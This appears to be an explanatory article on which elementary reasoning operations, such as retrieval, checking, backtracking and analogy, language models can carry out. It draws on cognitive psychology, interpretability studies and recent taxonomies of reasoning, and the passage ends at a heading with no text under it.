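# Which elementary reasoning operations language models can reproduce, and why some may be missing

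## What counts as an elementary operation, and what a model computes in one pass

Psychologists and computer scientists often describe reasoning as a sequence of small operations, such as recalling a fact, comparing two quantities, checking a result or going back when a line of thought fails. Large language models are neural networks trained to predict how text continues, and people now use them for work that requires a lot of reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these models can carry out every small operation used in human reasoning. When an operation seems to be missing, they also disagree about whether the cause is the network's design, the amount of computation it does before producing each word, or its training.

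An arithmetic puzzle shows what such operations look like. In the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told that D is 5. The right-hand column is then 5 + 5, so the solver recalls that this makes 10, writes 0 for T and carries 1. The next column adds L to itself plus the carry, so R must be odd. Further left, O plus E gives O again, so E and any carry must add up to 0 or 10. Since T is already 0, E must be 9 with a carry of 1. The leftmost column adds G to 5, so R is greater than 5. R is also odd and cannot be 9, so it is 7. A + A plus any carry must end in 9, which makes A 4 and L 8, and the leftmost column makes G 1. Only 2, 3 and 6 remain, and they fit only one way, giving 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

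In *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell observed from recordings of people thinking aloud that solvers assign the digits in roughly this order. There are 362,880 ways to give nine digits to nine letters, yet many people finish within ten minutes because they go first to the column with the fewest unknowns. In Simon and Newell's account, the solver moves from one state of knowledge to another ("D is 5" becomes "D is 5, T is 0, carry 1"), and an operator is whatever turns one state into the next. At every point the solver must choose which state to continue from and which operator to apply, so having an operator is separate from choosing it at the right moment.

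Thinking aloud also shows operations that an error-free solution would not need. The textbook chapter *Protocol Analysis* describes someone looking for a nine-letter word in a grid of letters. The solver spots the ending -ER, extends it backward to -INNER, gets stuck, returns to -ER and tries -DINER. The return is itself an operation, called backtracking. The search for a plausible fragment is another operator, which the solver applies several times. The chapter's definition of an operator is usefully loose. It covers any mental operation that the analyst cannot break down further, or need not break down for the purpose at hand.

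An elementary operation is a reasoning step that counts as a single unit at a stated level of description. The level of description is the part of this definition that matters here. Some writers call an elementary operation an atomic cognitive move.

### Single at one level, many at another

Even a step that seems as small as recalling that 3 + 4 = 7 consists of many smaller events. *Spanning seven orders of magnitude* (Anderson, 2002) places this step on a scale of human action that Newell drew up in 1990, in which an event at one level consists of many events at the level below. A neuron acts in about a millisecond and a neural circuit in about ten. A deliberate act takes about 100 milliseconds, what Newell called an operation takes about a second, and a "unit task", such as rewriting one line of algebra, takes about ten seconds.

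Anderson's own model of the mind, a computer program called ACT-R, illustrates this with equations. At the upper level, retrieving the stored fact 3 + 4 = 7 is one step. At the level below, the fact has an activation *A* = *B* + Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ, where *B* grows with past use of the fact, each *W*ⱼ is the attention given to one element of the current problem (here the 3 and the 4), and *S*ⱼ is the strength of the link from that element to the fact. The time to retrieve the fact is *F*e^(−*A*), where *F* is a constant below one second. Since *B* is roughly half the logarithm of the amount of practice, four times the practice halves the retrieval time. The description "the solver recalls the sum" leaves all of this out. At a still lower level, the parts are neurons and the operations are excitation and inhibition, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) put it in discussing the neuroscientist David Marr's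 levels of analysis.

Elementary operations can also be defined much more broadly. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) describe a child building a LEGO spaceship and count the child's check that the bricks hold together as one element, "verification". On Newell's scale, that check would be a series of deliberate acts: looking, pressing, and comparing the result with what should have happened.

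Behaviour also doesn't determine a unique list of elementary operations. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) offered a program called the Logic Theorist as a theory of how people find proofs. It worked by reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns of symbols. Its designers wanted a sufficient and convenient set of primitive processes, and took no particular care to match each one to an elementary human process. The claim that a language model lacks an operation such as comparison therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the level of detail at which operations are defined. Comparing two numbers, for example, has little in common with comparing two proof strategies.

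### One forward pass

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which is the running state at that token's position. Everything the model computes about the text so far has to be stored in these states.

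The states then pass through a fixed stack of layers, each with two parts. For each position, the attention part computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, which sum to 1, and uses them to mix information from those positions. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the state at each position without using any other. Both parts add their results to the running state, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. This process, from input to next token, is called a forward pass.

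A forward pass can contain more than one reasoning step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, is the next token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps first. A k-hop question requires chaining k separate facts, and this one is the simplest case, a two-hop question. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the classic example that Socrates is human and all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal.

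Lindsey and colleagues traced internal activity that stood for Texas between the activity for Dallas and the activity for Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. (The method is related to activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal state with one from another run to see whether the output depends on it.) The experiment establishes that the intermediate step happened and affected the answer in this case. It is less informative about how often such steps occur, since the tracing gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even here a direct shortcut from the question to Austin operated alongside the two-step route.

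The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can compute in one pass. Each layer performs many computations in parallel, but a computation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A contributor to the online discussion *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* points out that whatever an early layer computes at one position is available to every later layer at the positions after it, without passing through the text, and puts the number of layers on the order of 100. A longer prompt adds positions and so allows more parallel computation, but it does not extend the longest chain of dependent steps the model can compute.

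This is nearly the opposite of how Simon and Newell describe human thinking. In their account, a person runs one process at a time, using a short-term memory that holds a few symbols, and can continue for as many minutes as they choose. Simon and Newell remarked that a parallel system might well search for solutions in quite different ways.

Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before it answers, lets the model compute more steps in sequence than one pass allows. Each new token enters at the first layer, so a result that took all the layers to reach can be the starting point for another full pass. Text is the only route from the last layer back to the first, and it carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. People use paper in a similar way. Someone who replaces every T in the puzzle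 with a 0 no longer has to remember that T is 0.

### How the weights come about

What a layer computes depends on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in an enormous collection of documents. A procedure called gradient descent nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This procedure does not directly target operations such as comparing, checking or backtracking. Such an operation can form only if a rudimentary version of it already improves the predictions and each refinement improves them further.

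Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at, for example, a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely. The essay *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* says that this update strengthens the circuits that were active in a rewarded attempt and leaves the inactive ones alone. That is a simplification, because different abilities share weights, so changing one can affect another. But what training strengthens still depends on what the model does in its attempts. If a model performs some operation in one attempt out of a million, and training samples a thousand attempts at a problem, the chance that any of them contains the operation is about one in a thousand.

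### Representable, within one pass, learnable, used

Failing a task is poor evidence that a system lacks an operation. The Logic Theorist proved one theorem of *Principia Mathematica* in about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems in memory. With the axioms and only one earlier theorem, it took fifteen minutes, and with the axioms alone it failed, although its operations were the same each time. When people say that a language model "can't" do something, they may mean any of several things, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

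An operation is representable if some setting of the network's weights would carry it out. This depends on the architecture, and mathematicians can sometimes prove or disprove it without training a model. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that any actual model has them.

Whether the operation fits in one pass depends on how many layers the particular network has and how many steps must happen in sequence, which may be far fewer than the steps a person would take. Adding a hundred numbers one after another takes 99 additions, each waiting for the last. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, takes seven rounds, and a parallel machine can do all the additions in a round at once. If a procedure has no such shallow equivalent, and its chain of steps is longer than the network's stack of layers, no weights will let that network do it in a single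 pass, though the same network might manage it by writing out the steps.

An operation is learnable if training on the available data reaches weights that perform it. Even if a model has enough layers to perform an operation, gradient descent may never find suitable weights. A finding that an operation is not learnable therefore applies only to a given training method, and it may no longer hold if developers change the data or the reward.

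A trained model may also be able to perform an operation but not use it when a problem calls for it. The natural test is elicitation, which is prompting or light training meant to bring out an ability that a model already has. Li and colleagues told models which kinds of step to take and in what order, following the pattern of successful solutions. The strongest models' accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, while weaker models lost accuracy. The gain suggests that the strong models could already perform steps they were not taking, although they also no longer had to choose the steps themselves.

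If a model answers a four-hop question wrongly when it has to reply at once, the cause may be its architecture, its number of layers, or its training. If it succeeds after writing out the intermediate facts, the architecture itself can support the task. The model could still have too few layers to chain four facts in one pass, or training may never have taught it to do so.

The field is divided among four views, and each could be right about some operations and wrong about others. The first is that models have every elementary operation but go wrong in metareasoning, the monitoring and control of one's own reasoning, which includes choosing when to use an operation. The second is that the architecture makes some operations impossible, whatever the weights. The third is that a single forward pass is too small for some operations, again whatever the weights. The fourth is that a model with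 the right weights could perform the operation in the layers it has, but training provides no learning path, meaning a sequence of training signals by which gradient descent could reach those weights.

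## The elementary operations of human reasoning

Each of the four views includes claims about particular operations, so deciding between them requires a list of operations. Psychologists have not agreed on one, but researchers have been compiling candidates since the 1860s, from reaction times, recordings of people thinking aloud, computer simulations and, most recently, surveys of earlier research. These methods tend to yield operations of different sizes.

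Palmer and Kimchi (1986), in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, describe the idea behind most of these lists. A mental event has three parts: the information it starts with, an operation, and the information that comes out. Researchers can break the event into smaller events of the same kind, describe how information flows among them, and then break those down too, but they need a rule for stopping. Those who think in terms of software choose a set of simple, well-understood operations in advance and stop when they reach them. Others stop at operations that known physical parts carry out, as a physics student explains a sealed box of electronics by a circuit of resistors and capacitors. Many psychologists, perhaps most, follow neither rule and work at levels far above the most basic operations.

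Both stopping rules have a weakness. A set of operations picked in advance may be able to produce the behaviour and still be the wrong set, because different sets give different analyses of the same behaviour. Stopping at physical parts avoids that problem, but in 1986 nobody knew whether the parts that mattered for thought were neurons, molecules at the synapses or large assemblies of cells. A language model's parts are known exactly, but attention and MLP layers are as far below the level of a reasoning step as a computer's machine instructions are below a spreadsheet formula.

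### Timing the steps

The oldest method is to time people. Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988) tell its history in *Modern Mental Chronometry*. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders compared three tasks. In task A there is one signal and one response. In task B there are several signals, each with its own response. In task C there are several signals, but the person responds to only one of them and ignores the rest. Task C requires telling the signals apart, and task B also requires choosing a response, while task A requires neither. Donders therefore subtracted the reaction times:

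- time to discriminate = time for C − time for A
- time to select a response = time for B − time for C

Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first official laboratory of experimental psychology, extended the method and claimed to have isolated more than half a dozen processes, among them perception, association and judgment. In 1893 Wundt's student Oswald Külpe pointed out that different laboratories got very different durations for the same process. The subtraction works only if adding a step leaves all the other steps unchanged, and it probably doesn't. For instance, someone who expects several possible signals may look at each one differently from someone who expects only one.

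In 1969, Saul Sternberg introduced a way to identify the steps in a mental task by making steps harder without adding or removing any. Suppose that blurring a letter slows people by 60 milliseconds, and that giving them a longer list to remember slows them by 100. If the two changes affect separate, successive steps, making both should slow people by 160 milliseconds. If the combined delay is different, the changes probably affect the same step. Sternberg applied this logic to people who had to say whether an item belonged to a memorised list. He found additive effects, which suggested at least three stages: encoding the item, searching memory and selecting a response.

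In 1967, Michael Posner and Ronald Mitchell used response times to break down the seemingly single operation of comparing two letters. People had to say whether the letters were the same type, meaning both vowels or both consonants. They were fastest when the letters looked identical (AA), slower when only the names matched (Aa), and slowest when the letters were different vowels (Ae). Comparing shapes seems to need no stored knowledge, but a person has to retrieve names or categories from memory before comparing them.

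All of this assumes that one step finishes before the next begins. James McClelland showed in 1979 that if steps overlap and pass on partial results, two changes can have additive effects even without a strict sequence, or can interact even when they affect different steps. James Townsend had already proved that some parallel searches produce the same steadily rising reaction times as searching a list one item at a time. Meyer and colleagues conclude that researchers must establish whether steps overlap before they can infer a list of stages from reaction times.

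### Programs and production rules

Simon and Newell started instead with a program that could do the task. In their description of the strategy, researchers choose a set of basic processes, use them to write a program that solves problems people find hard, compare its steps with records of people solving the same problems, and revise it. They leave out anything people can't do, such as very rapid arithmetic. They also have to use the same basic processes for every new task. This last requirement is important because it is easy to find a set tailored to a single task.

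The designers of the Logic Theorist said its success suggested, but did not prove, that thinking requires only the program's few ways of handling patterns. Collecting records of human problem solving was slow, so Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to automate the work with a program that turned what a solver said into a description of the solver's changing knowledge.

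Still, what people say while solving a problem reveals little about the smallest operations. Simon and Newell estimated that each takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, much too fast to narrate. They saw a deeper difficulty in how people adapt to the task. Because of this, behaviour mostly reflects what the task demands, and it reveals the properties of the mind itself only when the task pushes the mind to a limit. Experimenters used such tasks to estimate, for example, that moving a symbol into or out of short-term memory takes 200 milliseconds and that storing one for the long term takes five to ten seconds.

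Newell (1972) wondered whether decades more of excellent papers, each on a new aspect of behaviour, would add up to a science of the human mind. Production systems offered a common framework. A production rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", for example "if the goal is to add a column and both digits are in view, retrieve their sum from memory". In *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993), the production rule plays the role that the stimulus-response bond played in older theories of learning. In ACT-R, separate modules for vision, memory, movement and other functions each put their results in a small store called a buffer. About every 50 milliseconds, one rule whose conditions match the contents of the buffers takes effect. A one-second operation on Newell's scale could therefore involve up to about twenty rules, or fewer if part of that second is spent waiting for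 a memory to be retrieved.

Even a single rule may be too large to count as an elementary operation. In 1985 Singley and Anderson measured how much learning one text editor helped people with another, and tried to predict the benefit from the number of production rules the two skills shared. For people moving between editors that handle one line at a time and a full-screen editor, shared rules predicted a transfer of 33%, but the measured transfer was 62%. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) explains the difference by splitting each rule into smaller elements, each of which either compares two pieces of information or copies a piece of information from one place to another. These elements don't depend on what the information is about, so very different tasks can share them.

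Suppose someone has learned to press a different finger for each letter and now sees a C. Taatgen breaks the response into eight elements:

1. Confirm that this is the letter task, and bring in the word "mapping".
2. Check that there is something to see.
3. Copy "mapping" into the request to memory.
4. Copy the letter C into the same request. (Memory answers "ring finger".)
5. Confirm the task again, and bring in the word "press".
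6. Check that memory has answered.
7. Copy "press" into the command to the hand.
8. Copy "ring finger" into the same command.

In this theory, the number of possible elements is finite because the mind's workspace has a fixed number of slots. The model can read from 24 slots and write to 21, which gives 24 × 21 = 504 copying elements. Taatgen counts another 1,188 that compare two slots or test whether a slot is empty. With practice, elements that regularly follow one another merge into larger units, and eventually steps 1 to 4 become a single rule. A step that is elementary for an expert can therefore consist of several elements for a beginner.

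The smaller elements account for the text-editor results better than whole rules do, but part of the improvement may come from the order in which the model lists a rule's conditions and actions. Taatgen notes that this order has a large effect on predicted transfer, and the program rearranges new lists to overlap as much as possible with old ones.

Two other consequences matter for language models. Binding a value to a variable is no longer a separate operation, because it amounts to linking two fixed slots. Control also needs no special machinery. In a separate paper, Taatgen argues that people's strategies for directing their own thinking can't be part of the mind's fixed architecture, because they are learned and differ from person to person. If that is right, metareasoning consists of the same small elements as other reasoning.

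### Analogy

Analogy is hard to break into a list of small steps because it involves many pieces of information at once. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983 describes it as a match between relations. Someone who compares an atom with the solar system ignores that the sun is hot and yellow, but keeps the relation that smaller bodies revolve around a larger one. Relations that belong to a connected system count for more than isolated ones, so the link between attraction and revolving is a better basis for the analogy than the difference in size alone. The person then uses something known about one side to make a guess about the other.

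Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this kind of transfer in 1980. People read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups, because a large force would set off explosives on the way. They then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only a few people used the story to find it, but most succeeded once the experimenters told them the story would help. They could evidently match the two situations but had failed to recall the first one when they needed it.

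### Twenty-eight elements, twelve of them operations

Li and colleagues built their taxonomy, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, by surveying existing theories. They collected 28 elements, which fall into four groups, and traced each element to earlier research in psychology and related fields. They then looked for the elements in written reasoning and found that models use nearly all of them, but differently than people do.

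Four of the 28 elements are invariants, meaning properties that valid reasoning must have: logical coherence, compositionality (building complex ideas from simpler ones), productivity (the ability to form an unlimited number of new thoughts) and conceptual processing (working with ideas instead of surface wording). Five are metacognitive controls: self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management and evaluation. Seven are representations, or ways of organising knowledge: sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial. The remaining twelve are operations.

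Only those twelve are operations in Palmer and Kimchi's sense, meaning that they turn an input into a different output. Coherence is a property of a whole line of reasoning, and a hierarchy is a format. The controls come closer, because choosing a strategy produces a result, but they act on the reasoning itself. In Li and colleagues' LEGO example, dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit changes the problem, whereas deciding to build the wings first changes only the plan. The same distinction separates verification, which checks a single step or conclusion, from evaluation, which judges whether the whole approach is making progress.

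| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context alignment | Picks a way of organising information that suits the task | Laying out the events before a war on a timeline |
| Knowledge alignment | Fits the problem to the known structures of its field | A doctor sorting symptoms by organ system |
| Verification | Checks a step or conclusion against a criterion | Multiplying a quotient by the divisor to see whether the original number returns |
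| Selective attention | Keeps relevant features and ignores the rest | Disregarding the colour of bricks when judging whether a wing will hold |
| Adaptive detail management | Moves to a finer or coarser level of detail | Turning from the load on one joint to the balance of the whole ship |
| Decomposition and integration | Splits a problem and combines the partial answers | Working out 23 × 14 as 230 + 92 |
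| Representational restructuring | Describes the problem in a new way | Seeing the sum of 1 to 100 as fifty pairs that each make 101 |
| Pattern recognition | Detects a structure that has occurred before | Spotting that *x*² − 9 is a difference of two squares |
| Abstraction | Draws a general principle from particular cases | Concluding after several collapses that heavy parts need more connections |
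| Forward chaining | Reasons from known facts to what follows | D is 5, so D + D makes 10, so T is 0 |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from a goal to what it requires | To board at noon, arrive by ten, so leave home by nine |
| Backtracking | Returns to an earlier choice after a failure | Erasing a sudoku digit that has led to a contradiction |

These are much larger units than Taatgen's. The list omits recalling a fact and comparing two items, although verification needs comparison and pattern recognition needs both. One entry, "decomposition and integration", combines two operations. Li and colleagues say they chose the twelve clusters they consider most fundamental from people's large repertoire, so they don't present the list as complete. Gandhi and colleagues studied only four reasoning habits in 2025: verification, backtracking, backward chaining and setting subgoals.

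### Two rival taxonomies

Cui, Jiang and colleagues, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, start from ACT-R. They divide reasoning into five capabilities and sixteen operations:

- goal setting: recognising what kind of task it is, and splitting the goal into parts
- knowledge retrieval: recalling facts, and recalling particular events
- carrying out procedures: following a rule, sorting things into classes, calculating, deducing, and reasoning about causes
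- making connections: linking related ideas, drawing an analogy, and inferring a rule from examples (induction)
- metacognition: checking one's own answer, judging whether the reasoning was sound, correcting mistakes, and updating working memory

The list is inspired by ACT-R, but its operations are much larger than ACT-R's. Calculating is a single operation in the list, whereas ACT-R would need many rules and retrievals to add two long numbers. Induction also combines several steps. In the test for it, a model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes up to twenty more triplets, is told whether each one fits, and then states the rule. To do this, it has to form a hypothesis, choose a triplet to test it, compare the answer with its prediction and revise the hypothesis.

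Cui and colleagues describe the operations as orthogonal, meaning that each can be measured independently. This is hard to reconcile with how they measure metacognition. The model first answers questions that test eleven of the other operations, then rates its confidence, judges its own reasoning and may change its answer. They acknowledge that the resulting scores depend on how well the model does the underlying tasks.

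Two of the same researchers, Sihang Jiang and Yanghua Xiao, also worked on a quite different scheme. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, July 2026) sorts 91 skills into 14 domains and three layers. The "primitive" layer contains perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer contains reasoning, two kinds of language ability, emotion and the understanding of other minds. The top, "integrative" layer contains metacognition, planning, creativity, moral reasoning, social reasoning and cultural competence.

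An ability belongs lower in this scheme if it appears early in childhood or if other abilities depend on it. Experimenters can measure attention and memory in infants, while performance on difficult planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood. When the two criteria disagree, dependence counts for more. A "primitive" ability is therefore one that other abilities depend on, and it may still be complicated. Fang and colleagues say that they have not independently validated the dependencies, and that the layers do not imply that language models develop as children do.

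The taxonomies disagree about ordinary operations. Fang and colleagues count memory as one of three foundations and Cui and colleagues count it as one of five capabilities, but it isn't among Li and colleagues' 28 elements. Li and colleagues treat checking a step as an operation separate from metacognitive control, while Cui and colleagues put self-checking under metacognition. Cui and colleagues also call updating working memory metacognitive, but in Taatgen's theory it would be little more than a copy. Cui and colleagues treat analogy as a single operation, whereas its closest equivalents in Li and colleagues' scheme are context alignment, pattern recognition and abstraction.

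Two studies could agree on everything a model does, yet one could report that it has every basic operation and the other that it lacks one. Much of the disagreement about basic operations is over how finely to divide reasoning, and the rest is over how to classify the operations, so testing models can't resolve it.

### A working list

Research on language models needs both small and large operations. Researchers who study a network's internal states tend to look for small ones, such as copying a token or comparing two numbers, while those who study written reasoning look for larger ones, such as checking and backtracking. The thirteen operations below come from the older theories and the recent taxonomies.

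| Operation | From what to what | Example | Possible parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | A cue to a stored fact | "Capital of Texas" brings up Austin | Single at this level |
| Copy | Content in one place to the same content in another | Writing 5 wherever D appears | Single at this level |
| Bind | A value and a role to a link between them | In "Ann paid Ben", Ann is the payer | Perhaps copying into a slot for the role |
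| Compare | Two items to same or different, or more or less | 7 is greater than 5 | Single for appearance; otherwise retrieval first |
| Apply a rule | A rule and a matching case to a result | Socrates is human, so he is mortal | Compare, bind, copy |
| Update a state | An old state and a change to a new state | A running total goes from 12 to 17 | Apply a rule, copy over the old value |
| Chain forward | Known facts to a distant conclusion | Solving the letter puzzle column by column | Repeated rules and updates |
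| Chain backward | A goal to the conditions that would meet it | Planning a journey from the arrival time | Rules in reverse, plus a store of open subgoals |
| Check | A result and a criterion to pass or fail | Substituting a solution back into its equation | Retrieve or recompute, then compare |
| Backtrack | A failed attempt to an earlier state with another choice open | Leaving a blind alley in a maze | Check, retrieve, update |
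| Abstract | Several cases to what they share | "Heavy parts need more connections" | Compare, discard differences |
| Map by analogy | Two situations to matched roles and a new inference | The fortress and the tumour | Retrieve, compare relations, bind, copy |
| Recast the problem | One description to another of the same problem | Counting colours instead of placing dominoes | Unclear |

The last column lists hypotheses. Retrieval and copying are the strongest candidates for single steps, since they appear as units in otherwise dissimilar theories. Binding is more doubtful. Taatgen can reduce it to a link between slots because the workspace has a fixed set of slots, but a story can introduce any number of people in roles new to the reader, and no fixed set could include a slot for each.

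Checking is a composite operation that is easy to get wrong. If a person checks a sum by recalling the answer they have just given, the two answers will always match. A useful check needs a second method of reaching the result, or a test that doesn't depend on the first method. Backtracking also needs more than its component operations. The solver must have recorded the earlier choice, and must mark the failed option to avoid choosing it again.

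A failure at a composite operation can have several causes. A model that can't draw an analogy may have failed to retrieve the earlier case, as most of Gick and Holyoak's readers did, or it may have retrieved the case but matched it wrongly. It may also be able to perform each step but never have learned to perform them in the right order. A success doesn't show that the model performed the steps a person would, because a network with many parallel computations may reach the same result in another way.

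Recasting is the hardest operation to break down. One example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corner squares removed. Trying out arrangements doesn't settle it. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Once the solver thinks of colours, the rest is counting and comparing. It is still unclear what brings colours to mind when the problem doesn't mention them. Simon and Newell recall that the Logic Theorist's designers thought sudden insight could come from trial and error guided by rules of thumb. If so, recasting would be a search built from ordinary operations. Their program offers little evidence on this point, because it looked for proofs in a notation its designers had chosen.

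## The view that models have the operations but misjudge when to use them

Most of Gick and Holyoak's readers could draw the analogy between the fortress and the tumour but didn't think to. On the first of the four views, language models are usually in the same position.

Supporters of this view point out that a model told to check a calculation, plan backward from a goal, or drop a failing approach and look for another will generally do it well, and can link two or three such moves. In long tasks where nobody gives these instructions, however, the model may keep building on a result it never checked, or try small variations of a fix that has already failed. Supporters attribute these failures to the model not recognising when an operation would help.

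If this view is right, models should use the operations in their written reasoning, but often at the wrong moments. A prompt that specifies only when to use each operation should then improve their results.

### What models and people write down

Most of the evidence on whether the operations appear comes from Li and colleagues, whose revised study covers 192,212 reasoning traces, or written chains of thought, from 18 models. To compare models with people, they wrote 30 problems that require no expert knowledge. Ten are story problems, which put a calculation into a short narrative. Ten ask for a diagnosis and a remedy. In one of these, a close friend takes a day or two to answer your texts but is attentive in person, and you have to work out what is going on and what to do about it. The other ten are case analyses, in which several parties want different things and no answer is plainly correct.

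The researchers hired 240 people online to think aloud while solving some of these problems, which gave 1,346 usable traces. Fifteen models each produced one trace per problem. Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the passages that showed each of the 28 elements and scored every element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). Longer traces contain more of every element, so Li and colleagues scaled the scores by the logarithm of length, which lowers the score of a trace twice as long as the median by about a tenth.

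Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, most of them more often. The table gives average scores for nine of these elements and how each score changes from story problems to case analyses.

| Element | People | Models | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | −0.72 | −0.64 |
| Selective attention | 0.97 | 1.52 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
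| Decomposition and integration | 0.86 | 1.52 | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Evaluation of progress | 0.61 | 0.94 | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Abstraction | 0.49 | 0.79 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| Representational restructuring | 0.47 | 0.74 | +0.46 | +0.48 |
| Verification of steps | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.46 | +0.24 | +0.14 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.17 |

Only two elements were noticeably more frequent in people: self-awareness (judging one's own knowledge and abilities) and context awareness (taking account of one's circumstances, including other people). Spatial organisation also scored slightly higher in people, 0.05 against 0.03, but hardly appeared in either group. Neither of the two larger gaps clearly points to a missing operation. In the problem about the friend, one person reasoned from their own need for reassurance, while a small model, Olmo-3-7B,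 analysed what "the user" had described. That difference is to be expected when a problem is addressed to "you". Some of the self-awareness was people remarking that they were bad at this type of problem, and self-awareness took up a larger share of their failed attempts than of their successful ones.

The scores describe text, and text that reads like an operation may not be one. A model can write "wait, let me check" and then repeat its previous line, and an annotator could still count the passage as verification. Coherent text can also mislead. On case analyses, logical coherence was clearly present in 99% of model traces, but its association with a correct answer was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. In people's traces, it was clearly present in 54%, and the association was 0.48.

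Verification was more informative, with an average score of 0.79 in the models' correct traces and 0.21 in their incorrect ones. At least some of the checks may therefore help models reach correct answers. But part of the difference probably comes from the mix of problems, because calculations are easy to recheck and models also get them right more often. Determining whether a given passage reflects an actual check requires evidence from inside the network.

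The annotator, GPT-4.1, is itself a language model. Li and colleagues developed its instructions using traces from 18 people that two human readers had scored, but they don't report how often it agreed with human readers on reasoning traces. A model's tidy paragraphs may also be easier for it to label than an automatic transcript of someone hesitating.

Comparing frequencies is also difficult because people leave practised steps unsaid. If practice merges small steps into larger ones, as in Taatgen's theory, an expert has less to report than a beginner. A person who glances back over a sum and finds it correct may say nothing. The higher scores for models therefore don't show that models check or abstract more than people do. But they make it hard to argue that any of the 28 elements is completely absent from what models write, although critics reply that the steps people can put into words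 are only a small part of thinking.

### What the larger human sample changed

The first version of the study drew a different contrast. It described people as nesting ideas in hierarchies and monitoring themselves, while models relied on "shallow forward chaining", but it had only 54 human traces, from 18 people, against 171,485 model traces. In one example, a puzzle about a chessboard with two missing corners, a person who may have seen the puzzle before solved it in 166 tokens by colouring the squares. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from January 2025, took 7,632 tokens, miscounted the colours along the diagonal, and repeated the same checks several times.

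The first version compared 30 hand-scored traces and found abstraction strongly present in 54% of the human traces and 36% of the models'. With 1,346 human traces, the order reversed, as the table shows. Hierarchical organisation, supposedly a human strength, scored 0.34 in people and 0.90 in models. Models still used more forward chaining, but this no longer looked like a weakness, because forward chaining was among the best predictors of a correct answer in both groups and the best one in people. Of the original contrasts, the gap in self-awareness remained.

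The larger sample also allowed new comparisons. People got 507 of the problems right and 836 wrong, enough to compare successful and failed reasoning, and most of them had worked on all three types of problem. These comparisons shifted the study's conclusion from which elements models use to when they use them. But the revision also used new problems, had GPT-4.1 score the compared traces instead of people, and adjusted for length, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the extra people.

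### Signs of bad timing

The study's best evidence that models misjudge when to use an operation is that they monitored their reasoning much less on open-ended problems. When people moved from story problems to case analyses, they checked steps and evaluated their progress nearly as much as before, while the models' scores for both fell by more than 0.7. People also kept track of goals slightly more often, while models did so much less often. The models thus monitored themselves least on the problems where mistakes are hardest to notice. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned this pattern from training on problems with checkable answers.

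The label "verification" covers both recomputing a sum and checking a case analysis, for example by looking for a party whose interests the argument has ignored. A model that rechecks sums but not case analyses may be misjudging when to check, or it may lack a good way to check an argument, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

The order of steps gives a second sign. Model traces most often begin by working forward from the given facts, as 45% of those on diagnosis problems did. The sequence most closely associated with success begins with selective attention before building a solution. This association across traces may not be causal, since an easier problem might lead to both this sequence and the right answer.

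Newer models show a similar gap between monitoring and control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, before they started work on a problem, to estimate how likely they were to solve it. After answering, the models rated how likely their answer was to be right. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy both times. But the models did not consistently write more or less when they were unsure, whereas people often recheck an answer they doubt.

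Equal effort isn't always a mistake, since extra work on a hopeless problem is wasted. When a model made several attempts at one problem, its ratings barely varied and did not reliably pick out the best answer. The models seem to have a fair sense of how hard a problem is, but not of whether a particular answer is correct. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether models monitor themselves at all or only simulate it. The view that models misjudge when to use their operations requires only that the ratings contain usable information.

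### Supplying the timing from outside

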